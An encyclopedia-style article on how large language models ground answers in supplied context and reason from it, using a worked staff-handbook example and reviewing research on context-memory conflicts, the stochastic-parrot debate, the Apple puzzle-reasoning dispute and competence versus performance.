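# Limits of Large Language Models in Grounding Answers and Reasoning from Context

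## Grounding, context and the kinds of failure

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and the trained program can then answer questions, summarise documents and write code. People often use it with text they supply, such as a contract, a set of search results or the rules of a workplace. The answer should then rest on that text, and researchers call such an answer *grounded*. Models often give answers that are not grounded, and researchers disagree about how to interpret these failures.

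In an invented example, Mira has worked full time at her company for six years. She gives an AI assistant the staff handbook and asks how many days of paid leave she has a year. Under the handbook's rules, full-time staff get 25 days, and anyone with five or more years of service gets 3 more, so the answer is 28. This question is easy, but small changes to the handbook or to the way Mira asks can make it harder.

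### What the model reads and what it has learned

Models process text in units called tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. An English token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*. The model produces its answer one token at a time, adding each new token to the input for the next.

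Some of the knowledge a language model uses to answer questions is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, or the model's memory. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial from Claude's developer, Anthropic, explains that this knowledge emerged as a side effect of learning to predict text and was not entered as a list of facts. It also has a cutoff date. For GPT-6 Astra, a leading model of 2026, OpenAI's product page *GPT-6 Astra* gives the date as April 30, 2026, and the model can learn about later events only from text it is given.

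The context is everything the model is given to read for one answer. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), counts the user's prompts, the conversation so far and any documents retrieved by a search as context. The context window is the most text a model can handle at once, including its own answer. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* calls it "working memory". Leading models of 2026 have windows of about a million tokens, which Anthropic equates to three copies of *Moby-Dick*. In a conversation, the model receives the whole exchange again with each new turn. When the window is nearly full, some applications have the model summarise the conversation and replace it with the summary, which can lose details.

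Retrieval means finding relevant passages in a document store or on the Web and placing them in the context. Mira's company might keep the handbook in such a store, so that the assistant receives only the leave chapter. This adds new information without changing the weights. Xu and colleagues note that disagreements between the context and the weights are therefore inevitable, because the weights still contain any outdated information they had before.

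In thinking mode, a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, using an estimated few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, according to OpenAI's documentation. Those tokens take up room in the context window, and the answer builds on them. The newest models mostly set the amount of reasoning themselves. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a model may skip thinking on a simple factual question, which Mira's appears to be. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol reject requests to turn reasoning off, so researchers cannot compare either model with and without it.

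### Attention

Today's large language models mostly descend from the transformer, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. Its central operation, attention, is how information moves from one place in the text to another. At each position the model computes three vectors, that is, three lists of numbers. The query stands for the kind of information that would be useful at that position, the key for the kind of information the position has to offer, and the value for the information itself. To update position $i$, the model multiplies its query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of each position $j$ it can read, which gives a match score for each. It then turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

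$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{l} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Longer vectors tend to give larger scores, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ corrects for that; without the correction, Vaswani and colleagues suspected, softmax would saturate and learning would slow. For all positions at once the formula is

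$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

An exponential is always positive, and the denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so the weights are positive and sum to one. Suppose the assistant has written "You have" and is about to produce a number, and only three places in the handbook matter, with scaled scores of 4, 2 and 0. Their weights are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The best match gets most of the weight, but the worst still contributes a little, and adding text to the handbook reduces the weight of the rest.

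Each layer of a model runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel (eight in the original design), and the model stacks many such layers. The matrices that turn text into queries, keys and values are learned in training and stay the same for every prompt, so even how the model processes a document depends on what it learned beforehand. Nothing in the formula gives the context precedence over the weights, so a model that follows the handbook when it contradicts the model's memory must have learned to do so in training.

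### What counts as a grounded answer

For a long time the usual check was whether the expected answer appeared somewhere in the response. Lee, Joo and colleagues (2023), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?*, thought this too lax and set two conditions. A model grounds its response in the context when it uses all the knowledge there that the question requires, and when it adds no knowledge from anywhere else, its own weights included. They count knowledge in atomic facts, short sentences with one piece of information each: "Napoleon is a French general" splits into "Napoleon is French" and "Napoleon is a general". If $C$ is the set of facts in the context, $C_G$ the subset needed for the question, and $P$ the set of facts in the response, the conditions are

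$$C_G \subseteq P \quad \text{and} \quad P \subseteq C$$

If the assistant tells Mira "25 days", it breaks the first condition because it leaves out the rule on length of service. "28 days, plus public holidays" breaks the second if the handbook doesn't mention public holidays, even if they are normally given. Lee and colleagues give the example of a personnel department that asks a model about job applicants' résumés. One response leaves out a qualification and undersells the applicant, and another credits the applicant with something from the model's memory.

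Under a literal reading of the conditions, a bare "28" would also fail, because it includes neither 25 nor 3, and 28 does not appear in the handbook. Questions that require arithmetic or inference are better served by a looser reading, in which the answer must use the necessary facts and everything in it must follow from the context.

The stricter standard changes the ranking of models considerably. Lee and colleagues scored 25 models on both conditions together and compared the results with scores from the older check. Two versions of Meta's Llama 2 scored 81.6 and 84.8 out of 100 on the older check, but 26.1 and 55.9 on grounding. The weaker version, which had not been trained for conversation, wrote long responses that mixed the supplied text with material from its weights. Across all the models, the more common fault was leaving out needed facts. These are 2023 systems, so their scores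 are weak evidence about current ones. But the two measures differ because they use different definitions, and better models will not change that.

Grounding is also different from truth. If a misprint in the handbook gives 25 days where Mira's contract gives 27, the answer "28" is grounded but false. If the leave chapter is missing from the file and the assistant answers "28" because many employers offer about that much, the answer may be true, but it is ungrounded. Whether a user should want a grounded answer or a true one depends on the job. Mira wants the assistant to follow the handbook when she asks about her employer's leave rules. Someone who asks for the capital of Germany and happens to have supplied a document full of errors probably wants the true answer, Berlin.

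A model can cite a document that supports its answer without having taken the answer from it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), a paper on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), considers a model that receives a document naming Berlin as the capital, answers "Berlin" and cites the document. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have already had the answer and looked for a passage that agreed, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The reader sees the same words either way. On questions based on Wikipedia, Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful in this sense. Training that rewarded the models for correct answers did not lower the rate.

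Mira's 28 has the same ambiguity, since 25 days is an ordinary allowance and extra days for long service are an ordinary perk. One way to test this is to change the handbook's 25 to 31, ask again, and check whether the answer changes to 34. Lee and colleagues had annotators alter key facts in their Wikipedia passages for this purpose. Many experiments in this field give models false or odd documents because an answer that fits an ordinary document doesn't show whether the model used the document or its memory.

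The word "grounding" has other meanings. In robotics it means turning an instruction into a movement, and in computer vision it means linking a phrase to a region of an image. Philosophers also use it for an older question, whether words a system has learned from text alone refer to anything, and some argue that text alone cannot supply meaning. That question is separate, because an assistant that works out 28 from the handbook has given a grounded answer whether or not "leave" means anything to it.

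### The handbook, altered

Suppose the handbook instead *takes away* 3 days of Mira's leave after five years of service, leaving her with 22. Because seniority almost always brings more leave, a model may answer 28 even with the actual rule in its context. This is a context-memory conflict, in which the context contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. Xu and colleagues trace most of these conflicts to the passage of time, which leaves the weights out of date, and to misinformation in the documents. It is less clear how often they occur in practice. In the keynote lecture *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) reported that conflicts are rare in text that a real search returns, and that artificial test sets exaggerate their effect. A failure rate measured on invented conflicts is therefore a poor guide to how often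 ordinary users will encounter such failures.

A model can also fail because a question resembles a familiar one. In a famous puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar *more than* the ball, so the ball costs five cents. Suppose Mira writes that she and a colleague have 11 days of leave left between them and that the colleague has 10, then asks how many she has. The answer is 1, but a model that responds to the resemblance will answer half a day, as if the colleague had 10 days more than Mira. Researchers test for this by slightly changing a known problem and checking whether the answer changes as it should. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes plain failure at a task from the kind these tests detect, in which performance looks adequate but fails under minor variations.

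Length is a problem even when the text fits in the context window. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a 300-page handbook is about 120,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of a million-token window. The whole handbook is available to the model, but the two sentences that matter to Mira now sit among rules on sick leave, parental leave and leave for part-time staff, each with its own number of days. Passages like these, which resemble the needed evidence but do not answer the question, are called distractors. Anthropic's documentation warns that accuracy and recall decline as the token count grows, which it calls "context rot".

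Documents can also conflict with each other, and the model's memory need not be involved. The company's document store may hold two editions of the handbook, one with a basic allowance of 25 days and a newer one with 27. An assistant that answers 28 from the old edition meets the second of Lee and colleagues' conditions, because the context supports everything it says. It fails the first, because the dates of the editions are among the facts the question requires. If neither edition has a date, the grounded answer is that the two editions give different allowances. Xu and colleagues list a third kind of conflict, within the model's memory, where the model gives different answers to differently worded versions of one question. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) still uses the same three-part classification. Conflict within memory can arise without any document, so it is separate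 from the question of grounding.

Finally, the facts may arrive one at a time. Mira supplies the original handbook and asks about the rules. Later she mentions her six years of service, and later still that she has taken 9 days this year. She then corrects the 9 to 7, because two of those days were cancelled, and asks how many she has left. The answer is 21. This is a multi-step question because the model must combine the basic allowance, the service rule, her six years and the corrected number of days taken. A model that uses the first figure answers 19. Song and colleagues report that earlier information disrupts the recall of newer updates much more in language models than in people. In a very long conversation, the correction may also have been left out of a summary, and the model then can't recover it by reading more carefully.

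Researchers disagree about whether such failures show anything about the answers that models get right. The answer "half a day" to the altered puzzle shows that the wording in the context did not settle the outcome on that occasion. Concluding that the model also solves the original puzzle by resemblance requires assuming that the same process produced both answers. The answers alone cannot establish this, since a correct answer, like the citation for Berlin, could have been produced in more than one way. Augenstein mostly accepts the conclusion, and describes language models as "excellent at recitation, not at reasoning". Other researchers think a model can reason but do so unreliably, much as a person who knows arithmetic can misread a question. Still others doubt that using patterns and reasoning are two different things. Song and colleagues note that researchers mostly have to judge a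 model's reasoning from its outputs, and write that it "remains controversial" whether the procedure behind those outputs resembles a human one.

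## The view that the failures show shallow pattern use

Some researchers think a model's wrong answers show how it gets its right ones. On this view, a model that answers "half a day" to Mira's puzzle also solves the original bat-and-ball problem by matching it to similar training text. It will be right when a question is close enough to that text and wrong otherwise. The view began as an argument about meaning, when models could barely add two-digit numbers.

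### From the octopus to approximate retrieval

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made that argument with a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages over an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It can handle small talk, and when A describes a new invention, a coconut catapult, it responds with the kind of praise B used to give. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the only materials at hand. The octopus can't help because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with the things they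 refer to.

Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate. Even a model that answered every question correctly would not disprove this. But experiments can test a prediction in their octopus story, that a system with only patterns will fail in a situation unlike any it has met. The story's bear attack is a poor test today because models have been trained on a great deal of text about bears and sticks, while the octopus had only two people's messages.

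A year later, Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave the view its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely the forms are to combine and "without any reference to meaning". Taken literally, this is the strong claim that surface statistics produce everything a model writes. A weaker claim is that surface statistics often determine the answer, even when the context contains what the model needs to work it out. People on both sides often argue about one claim while citing evidence for the other.

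Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested the idea in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). Autoregression means token-by-token prediction. They reasoned that a system trained this way on internet text should do better when the task, the input or the correct answer is common in such text, even where frequency makes no logical difference. One task used a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was unlikely, though the decoding procedure is the same. When McCoy's group later tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, accuracy was higher but still depended on probability. Song and colleagues report that other studies also identify next-token training as the reason models keep using learned patterns after the context has changed.

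Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who works on automated planning, calls what models do "approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns the stored record that matches a query, a language model has no such records and assembles something that resembles the text it has seen. The result can pass for a worked-out answer. His paper *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 solved about 30% of problems about rearranging stacks of blocks. When the researchers replaced the names of the objects and actions with unrelated words but kept the structure of each problem, GPT-4's success rate fell sharply. The new names do not affect conventional planning programs, since they use only the structure.

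### The inference from changed answers

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for almost thirty years that neural networks generalize poorly beyond their training examples. In *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, he says that no one can build a reliable agent on a system whose answer changes when someone alters "a word or two in irrelevant ways".

1. A system that answers by applying a rule uses only the details that the rule mentions.
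2. Its answer therefore stays the same when only other details change.
3. Language models' answers often change when only other details change.
4. So language models are not applying the rule.

Under the handbook's rule, Mira's leave depends on her hours and her years of service. If the assistant gives her 28 days but gives Tomas 25 for the same hours and service, the name has affected the answer, which the rule does not allow. Marcus bases the third step partly on a study of altered school arithmetic problems, in which changing only the names could shift results by about 10%.

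Proponents of this view add that without the rule, a model can rely only on resemblance to training text, and they draw three predictions from this. First, a model's errors on an altered problem should lean towards the answer to the familiar version, such as half a day, rather than a random number. Second, accuracy should fall as problems get longer, because long examples are rarer in training text, even though the rule is the same at every length. Third, models should mostly fail on newly invented problems, unless only the wording is new. Later experiments tested the first prediction with altered riddles and the third with an invented language. Apple ran the best-known test of the second.

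### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested models on four puzzles whose rules stay fixed while the number of objects grows. They chose puzzles because they distrusted standard mathematics tests, whose problems may have been in the models' training data. The models they tried did worse on the 2025 edition of an American mathematics competition than on the 2024 edition, although people had done better on the 2025 edition.

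| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $n$ disks from the first of three pegs to the last, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^n - 1$ |
| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers along a line with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ |
| River Crossing | Take $n$ actors and their $n$ agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
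| Blocks World | Rearrange $n$ blocks from two stacks into one, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to $n$ |

The number of moves grows fastest in the Tower of Hanoi. To move $n$ disks, the solver moves the $n-1$ smaller disks out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

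Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking mode, and compared DeepSeek's R1, which reasons before answering, with V3, which doesn't. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens and made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move failed the whole attempt. The solution did not have to be the shortest.

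On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the thinking models or better. On medium-sized puzzles, the thinking models did better. Past a size that varied with the model and the puzzle, the accuracy of both kinds fell to near zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks. Close to that point, the thinking models began to write less reasoning, though they had plenty of tokens left. Adding the full solution procedure to the prompt barely changed the size at which accuracy collapsed. Claude was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, sometimes breaking a rule as early as the fourth move. The paper's explanation is that large River Crossing puzzles are probably scarce on the Web, so a puzzle's difficulty for a model depends more on what the model saw in training than on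 the number of steps. The paper suggests that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

Critics replied within days. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that listing a move takes about ten tokens. A full list for $n$ disks needs about $10(2^n - 1)$ tokens, so a list for more than 12 disks would not fit within the 64,000-token limit. This is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the larger towers in a revised version. But the limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the list needs only about 2,550 tokens. Marcus made this objection in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, and Lawsen accepted that the collapse comes well before the limit. In a revised comment, Lawsen says that models choose to stop early. Chan (2025), in *beware general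 claims about generalizable reasoning*, found some support for that in a partial rerun. From nine disks up, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then printed a wrong list of moves without working through it.

Small slips also add up. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of completing the tower is

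$$P(\text{solved}) = p^{\,2^n - 1}$$

With $p = 0.997$, the chance of finishing without an error is 91% for five disks, 46% for eight and 5% for ten. A model that knew the rule but made three errors per thousand moves would therefore show something very like a collapse. However, *The Illusion of Thinking* contains evidence that a constant error rate does not fully explain the results. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50, which suggests an error rate of about 2% per move. At that rate, a model would complete only about half its five-disk towers, but Claude completed nearly all of them. So the error rate rose with the size of the puzzle. Chan's observation suggests that this was partly because the model had stopped working through the moves, at least on the largest towers.

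A transcript in *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of reasoning tests, shows such a failure. Qwen3-4B, a small model running without thinking mode, made 22 correct moves on a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi and then placed a large disk on a smaller one. Its output continued with invalid moves and, after 63 in total, stated that the puzzle was finished. Seven disks need at least 127 moves, while 63 is the minimum for six. The match could be a coincidence, but the shallow-pattern view predicts this kind of error.

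Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether randomness in how models choose tokens caused the failures. When they turned it off for DeepSeek-R1, the model's accuracy still collapsed at eight disks. With the randomness on, the model solved 18% of the eight-disk towers. This rules out randomness as the main cause, but a model can still make mistakes without it.

Lawsen's most damaging point concerned River Crossing. The paper used a three-person boat for all larger groups, which makes the puzzle unsolvable with six or more pairs, so models scored zero on puzzles that had no solution. The revised paper drops those sizes and answers that models already failed at three pairs, where a solution exists. That answer holds, but Chan found a problem with the explanation that models failed because examples of the puzzle are scarce. The three-pair version is a classic, known as "missionaries and cannibals"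 or "jealous husbands", and its solution is on Wikipedia. When Chan used the familiar names in place of "actors and agents", the models did much better. Sometimes they printed the right solution after reasoning that had failed to reach it, which suggests that they had memorized it. Chan is a critic of the paper and offers this as the best case for it. The check is informal and has no published scores, but it matches the third step of the inference exactly, because the results changed when only the names did.

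The other replies concerned what counts as solving a puzzle. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk tower, and nearly all the programs were right, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. Marcus answered that a model can copy such a program from the Web without understanding it. Since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, a correct program is weak evidence either way. Chan similarly argued that the printed procedure had not helped because models had already learned it and had trouble carrying it out hundreds of times. Shojaee and colleagues then supplied a procedure for the less familiar Checker Jumping puzzle, and it did not help either. But that procedure is a search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends. Following it takes much more than carrying out a fixed list of steps, so this result is weaker evidence than the one for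 the tower.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, with each request starting where the last had ended, so that output length could not matter. Gemini still failed at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks and often making legal moves back and forth without progress. On solvable versions of River Crossing, Gemini reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. This task is easier than its size suggests, because two pairs can repeatedly cross and one pair row back, which keeps every actor with the right agent. Still, the method takes 197 crossings, so Gemini could carry out a long sequence without error when each step was simple. It had the most difficulty with five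 pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work.

These results fit an account in which a puzzle's structure matters as well as its familiarity. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) develops such an account for the same four puzzles. It relates how well a model can learn each puzzle to the length of the solution, the number of possible moves and how local the effects of each move are. All the language models in the Apple dispute date from 2025 or earlier, so these experiments don't show where the collapse would come for the leading models of late 2026, or whether it would come at all.

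### Always, sometimes and never

Even if every disputed result held up, the failures would not prove that models use only shallow patterns. A changed answer shows that the model did not apply the rule correctly on at least one of the two occasions, which rules out a system that always applies the rule, as a calculator does. The model could still apply the rule on some occasions and take a shortcut on others.

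A little algebra shows how much a drop in accuracy can establish. Suppose a model applies the rule on a share $q$ of occasions and otherwise goes by resemblance. Let resemblance give the right answer to a fraction $s$ of the original problems and $s'$ of the altered ones. If the rule always gives the right answer, the two accuracies are

$$A = q + (1-q)s, \qquad A' = q + (1-q)s'$$

and the drop is

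$$A - A' = (1-q)(s - s') \le 1 - q$$

If accuracy falls from 95% to 75% when problems are altered, the model was going by resemblance at least 20% of the time, provided that any slips in applying the rule are equally common on both versions. The same figures are consistent with a model that usually applies the rule, and with one that never does but gets three-quarters of the altered problems right by resemblance alone. Anyone who claims that the model never applies the rule has to explain what that resemblance consists of, which gets harder as the alterations get stranger. Researchers also need to ask the *same* question several times, since many models vary their answers even when nothing has changed.

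People are inconsistent too. Alexander (2022), in *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling*, asked a five-year-old some of Marcus's test questions, and argued that human thinking is also messy and resembles a clean model of the world only when it goes well. Chan admits to being almost certainly unable to write out 1,023 Tower of Hanoi moves without a mistake. If such mistakes showed that a person didn't understand the rule, few people would understand it. Marcus, in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, replies that people fail because they lack memory, which can't excuse a computer with gigabytes of it. He argues elsewhere that we build machines to do what we can't. These replies give a good reason not to trust a language model with a long procedure, but they leave open whether the model had learned the rule and lost track of the current step.

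This evidence supports the weak claim. McCoy's ciphers, Kambhampati's renamed blocks and Chan's renamed river puzzle all show that familiar wording or likely answers affect results when they should not. Some of the same evidence counts against the strong claim. GPT-4 decoded 13% of the *unlikely* messages, which it can hardly have copied from its training text. There may also be no single answer to whether models apply rules. In *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) survey more than 300 papers and conclude that reasoning in these systems is a family of behaviours that depend on the task and the setting, and that gains in one may not carry over to another.

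Soon after the Apple paper, reasoning models were winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the "intellectual whiplash" of this reversal. By November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the old "stochastic parrots" slogan had become a joke. Aaronson added a note to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) for readers who took the title as an insult to the models.

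Marcus's recent writing is more guarded than the slogan. After OpenAI published a batch of mathematical results in October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or might equally be a clever use of proof-checking software and artificial training data, with no generality outside mathematics. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called that result "truly, genuinely amazing" and argued that current AI could not have reached it without extensive human guidance. These doubts concern how general and how independent the systems are, and a system limited in both respects could still have reasoned through much of a proof.

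## The view that models can reason but do so unreliably

On this view, a model that answers "half a day" to Mira's puzzle may still be able to solve it, and may have failed on that occasion for some other reason, such as misleading wording, a crowded context or too little room to work. The view rests on a distinction between having an ability and showing it on a given occasion, which linguists and psychologists drew long before language models existed.

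### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance in 1965. Competence is what a system knows, meaning the internal rules and states that explain an ability. Performance is what the system does when it uses that knowledge. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of native English speakers, who sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday" and get lost in sentences with several nested clauses. They make these mistakes because their memory and attention are limited, even though they know the grammar. When the same people fail to understand Mandarin, it is because they don't know the language.

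To tell whether a subject lacks an ability or is only prevented from showing it, psychologists remove the obstacle. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. In an experiment that needed only their eyes, infants stared longer at objects that floated without support, so they did expect things to fall. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it much more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

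Firestone applied the same test to image-recognition programs. Some of these programs labelled patterns of visual noise as a "crossword puzzle", but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from such labels, people chose the programs' labels more often than chance would predict. The fixed list could therefore explain mistakes that had seemed to show that the programs saw nothing as people do. It could not explain why nine image-recognition networks could barely judge whether two shapes were the same. On one problem of this kind, people needed six examples, while the best network was still close to guessing after a million.

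*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) applies the idea of task demands to language models. A task demand is a feature of a test that makes it harder for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. In an arithmetic test, turning the sums into a story adds a task demand, but using larger numbers does not, because it makes the arithmetic itself harder.

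One of their problems has the same form as the bat and the ball. A chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. Hu and Frank scored such problems in two ways. In one, the model wrote an answer. In the other, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the right answer and to the tempting one. For an answer $a$ made of $n$ tokens, the score was

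$$S(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(a_t \mid \text{problem}, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

The average keeps longer answers from losing just because of their length. The model passes if the right answer has the higher score. Both methods use the same probabilities but can give different results. Suppose each answer is a single token, and a model gives the right answer a probability of 20%, the tempting wrong answer 10%, and various other continuations the remaining 70%. The model passes the comparison, but if it samples tokens according to these probabilities, it writes the right answer only one time in five.

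Hu and Frank made similar comparisons for number patterns, word prediction and grammar. The more demanding method gave lower scores, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training. However, a higher score on the easier method can reveal hidden knowledge only if it also beats chance, since a model that chooses at random between two answers is right half the time.

### What the view predicts

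This view takes its predictions from the method used by Firestone and by Hu and Frank, though neither work argues that language models reason. If a model has the competence, its failures should become rarer when it has more room to work, clearer instructions or easier access to the evidence. For example, an assistant might wrongly answer 28 from the altered handbook, which *removes* 3 days of Mira's leave after five years. Mira could let it write out the calculation, tell it to follow the handbook even where the rule is unusual, or give it only the leave chapter. If it then answers 22, it was able to apply the rule all along. In the earlier algebra, $q$ was the share of occasions on which a model applies the rule. On the view that models reason unreliably, $q$ is above zero and rises as obstacles are removed, whereas the strong shallow-pattern claim puts it at zero.

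"Performance" could become an excuse for every failure. But in Nim's case, if the assistant is given only the leave chapter, a plain instruction and plenty of space, and still answers 28 every time, the best explanation is that it can't apply the rule. In the Apple experiments, adding the full solution procedure to the prompt barely changed where models collapsed, which counts against the prediction about instructions. A prompt can also give too much help. One that contains "25 minus 3" tests subtraction, not whether the model can find and apply the rule.

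Deciding what counts as an obstacle is also hard. Hu and Frank list the need to hold back a response among the demands that can hide a child's ability. In the chair-and-coat problem, though, holding back the tempting answer is the ability being tested. Similarly, a model that can't set aside the usual rule about seniority when reading the altered handbook might be a good reasoner with a bad habit, or it might lack part of the ability to read. For grounded answers, the second description seems better, because a user who supplies a document wants the model to follow it even when it is surprising.

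The word "can" sets a low bar. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people solving visual puzzles, counts a puzzle as within human competence if any person could solve it in principle. But the study's average scores depended on who took part, how much they were paid and how much time they had. By a similar standard, a model can solve a problem even if it succeeds only once in 50 attempts.

### Rules for invented languages

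Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, used this low bar to test the strong stochastic-parrot claim, that surface statistics explain everything a model writes. They made up rules for fictional languages and described them in ordinary English, without examples of finished output. The rules required things that are rare or unknown in real text, so following common patterns would often lead a model to the wrong answer. They also searched eight large collections of training text for distinctive phrases from the prompts and answers. The few matches came from unrelated text, such as an embroidery manual.

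They tested five set-ups:

- Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with thinking mode on
- the same model with thinking mode off
- OLMo-2-32B, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI
- Meta's Llama 3 70B in its base version, which has no training in following instructions
- an OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-4o in its text and GPT-4 in its table of model features

Each set-up produced 50 separate outputs for each of seven rules, or 1,750 in all. The rules fall into three families.

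The story family tests whether models merely repeat odd text from the prompt. One prompt asked for an ordinary English story. Another listed rare letter pairs, such as VF and QJ, as the building blocks of a possible language, but asked for a story in English. A third gave the same list and asked for a story in the new language. The table gives the median share of letter pairs in the output that came from the list, after the researchers removed surrounding text such as repeated prompts.

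| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, English requested | Pairs listed, new language requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3, thinking on | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |

Showing the models the pairs had a small effect, and telling them to use the pairs had a very large one. Llama was the exception, with no reliable difference between the last two conditions. The other models responded to the list's purpose, but this shows little about reasoning, because any string of listed pairs counted as a success.

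In the double-verb family, models had to write English stories with an extra, irrelevant verb in every clause, marked with the ending "-qw". A stricter version required the two verbs to be unrelated in meaning, unlike normal English, where neighbouring words usually belong to the same topic. In all five set-ups, the paired verbs were less similar under the stricter version. However, the models often misapplied the rule. For example, GPT-4o wrote "The king lovedqw sleep his daughter dearly", where the extra verb is suitably random but the ending is on the wrong verb. The similarity measure doesn't detect that error.

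The translation family is the most informative because it has answer keys. In one of its two rules, digits and punctuation replace words, and the model has to translate "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad." The digit 3 stands for a pronoun, 7 for "father", 8 for "cat" and 9 for the verb "to be". Adding 5 makes a person female or puts a verb in the past tense. The digit 4 marks possession on pronouns, and 6 marks it on other words.

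| English | Translation | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Her | 354 | pronoun, female, possessive |
| mother's | 756 | male parent, made female, possessive |
| cat | 8 | cat |
| was happy | 95! | be, past, positive feeling |
| His | 34 | pronoun, possessive |
| cat's | 86 | cat, possessive |
| father | 7 | male parent |
| was sad | 95# | be, past, negative feeling |

The full answer is `354075608095!-3408607095#-`, with 0 for each space and a dash after each sentence. The prompt spells out the digits as words, so a model can't succeed by copying characters from it.

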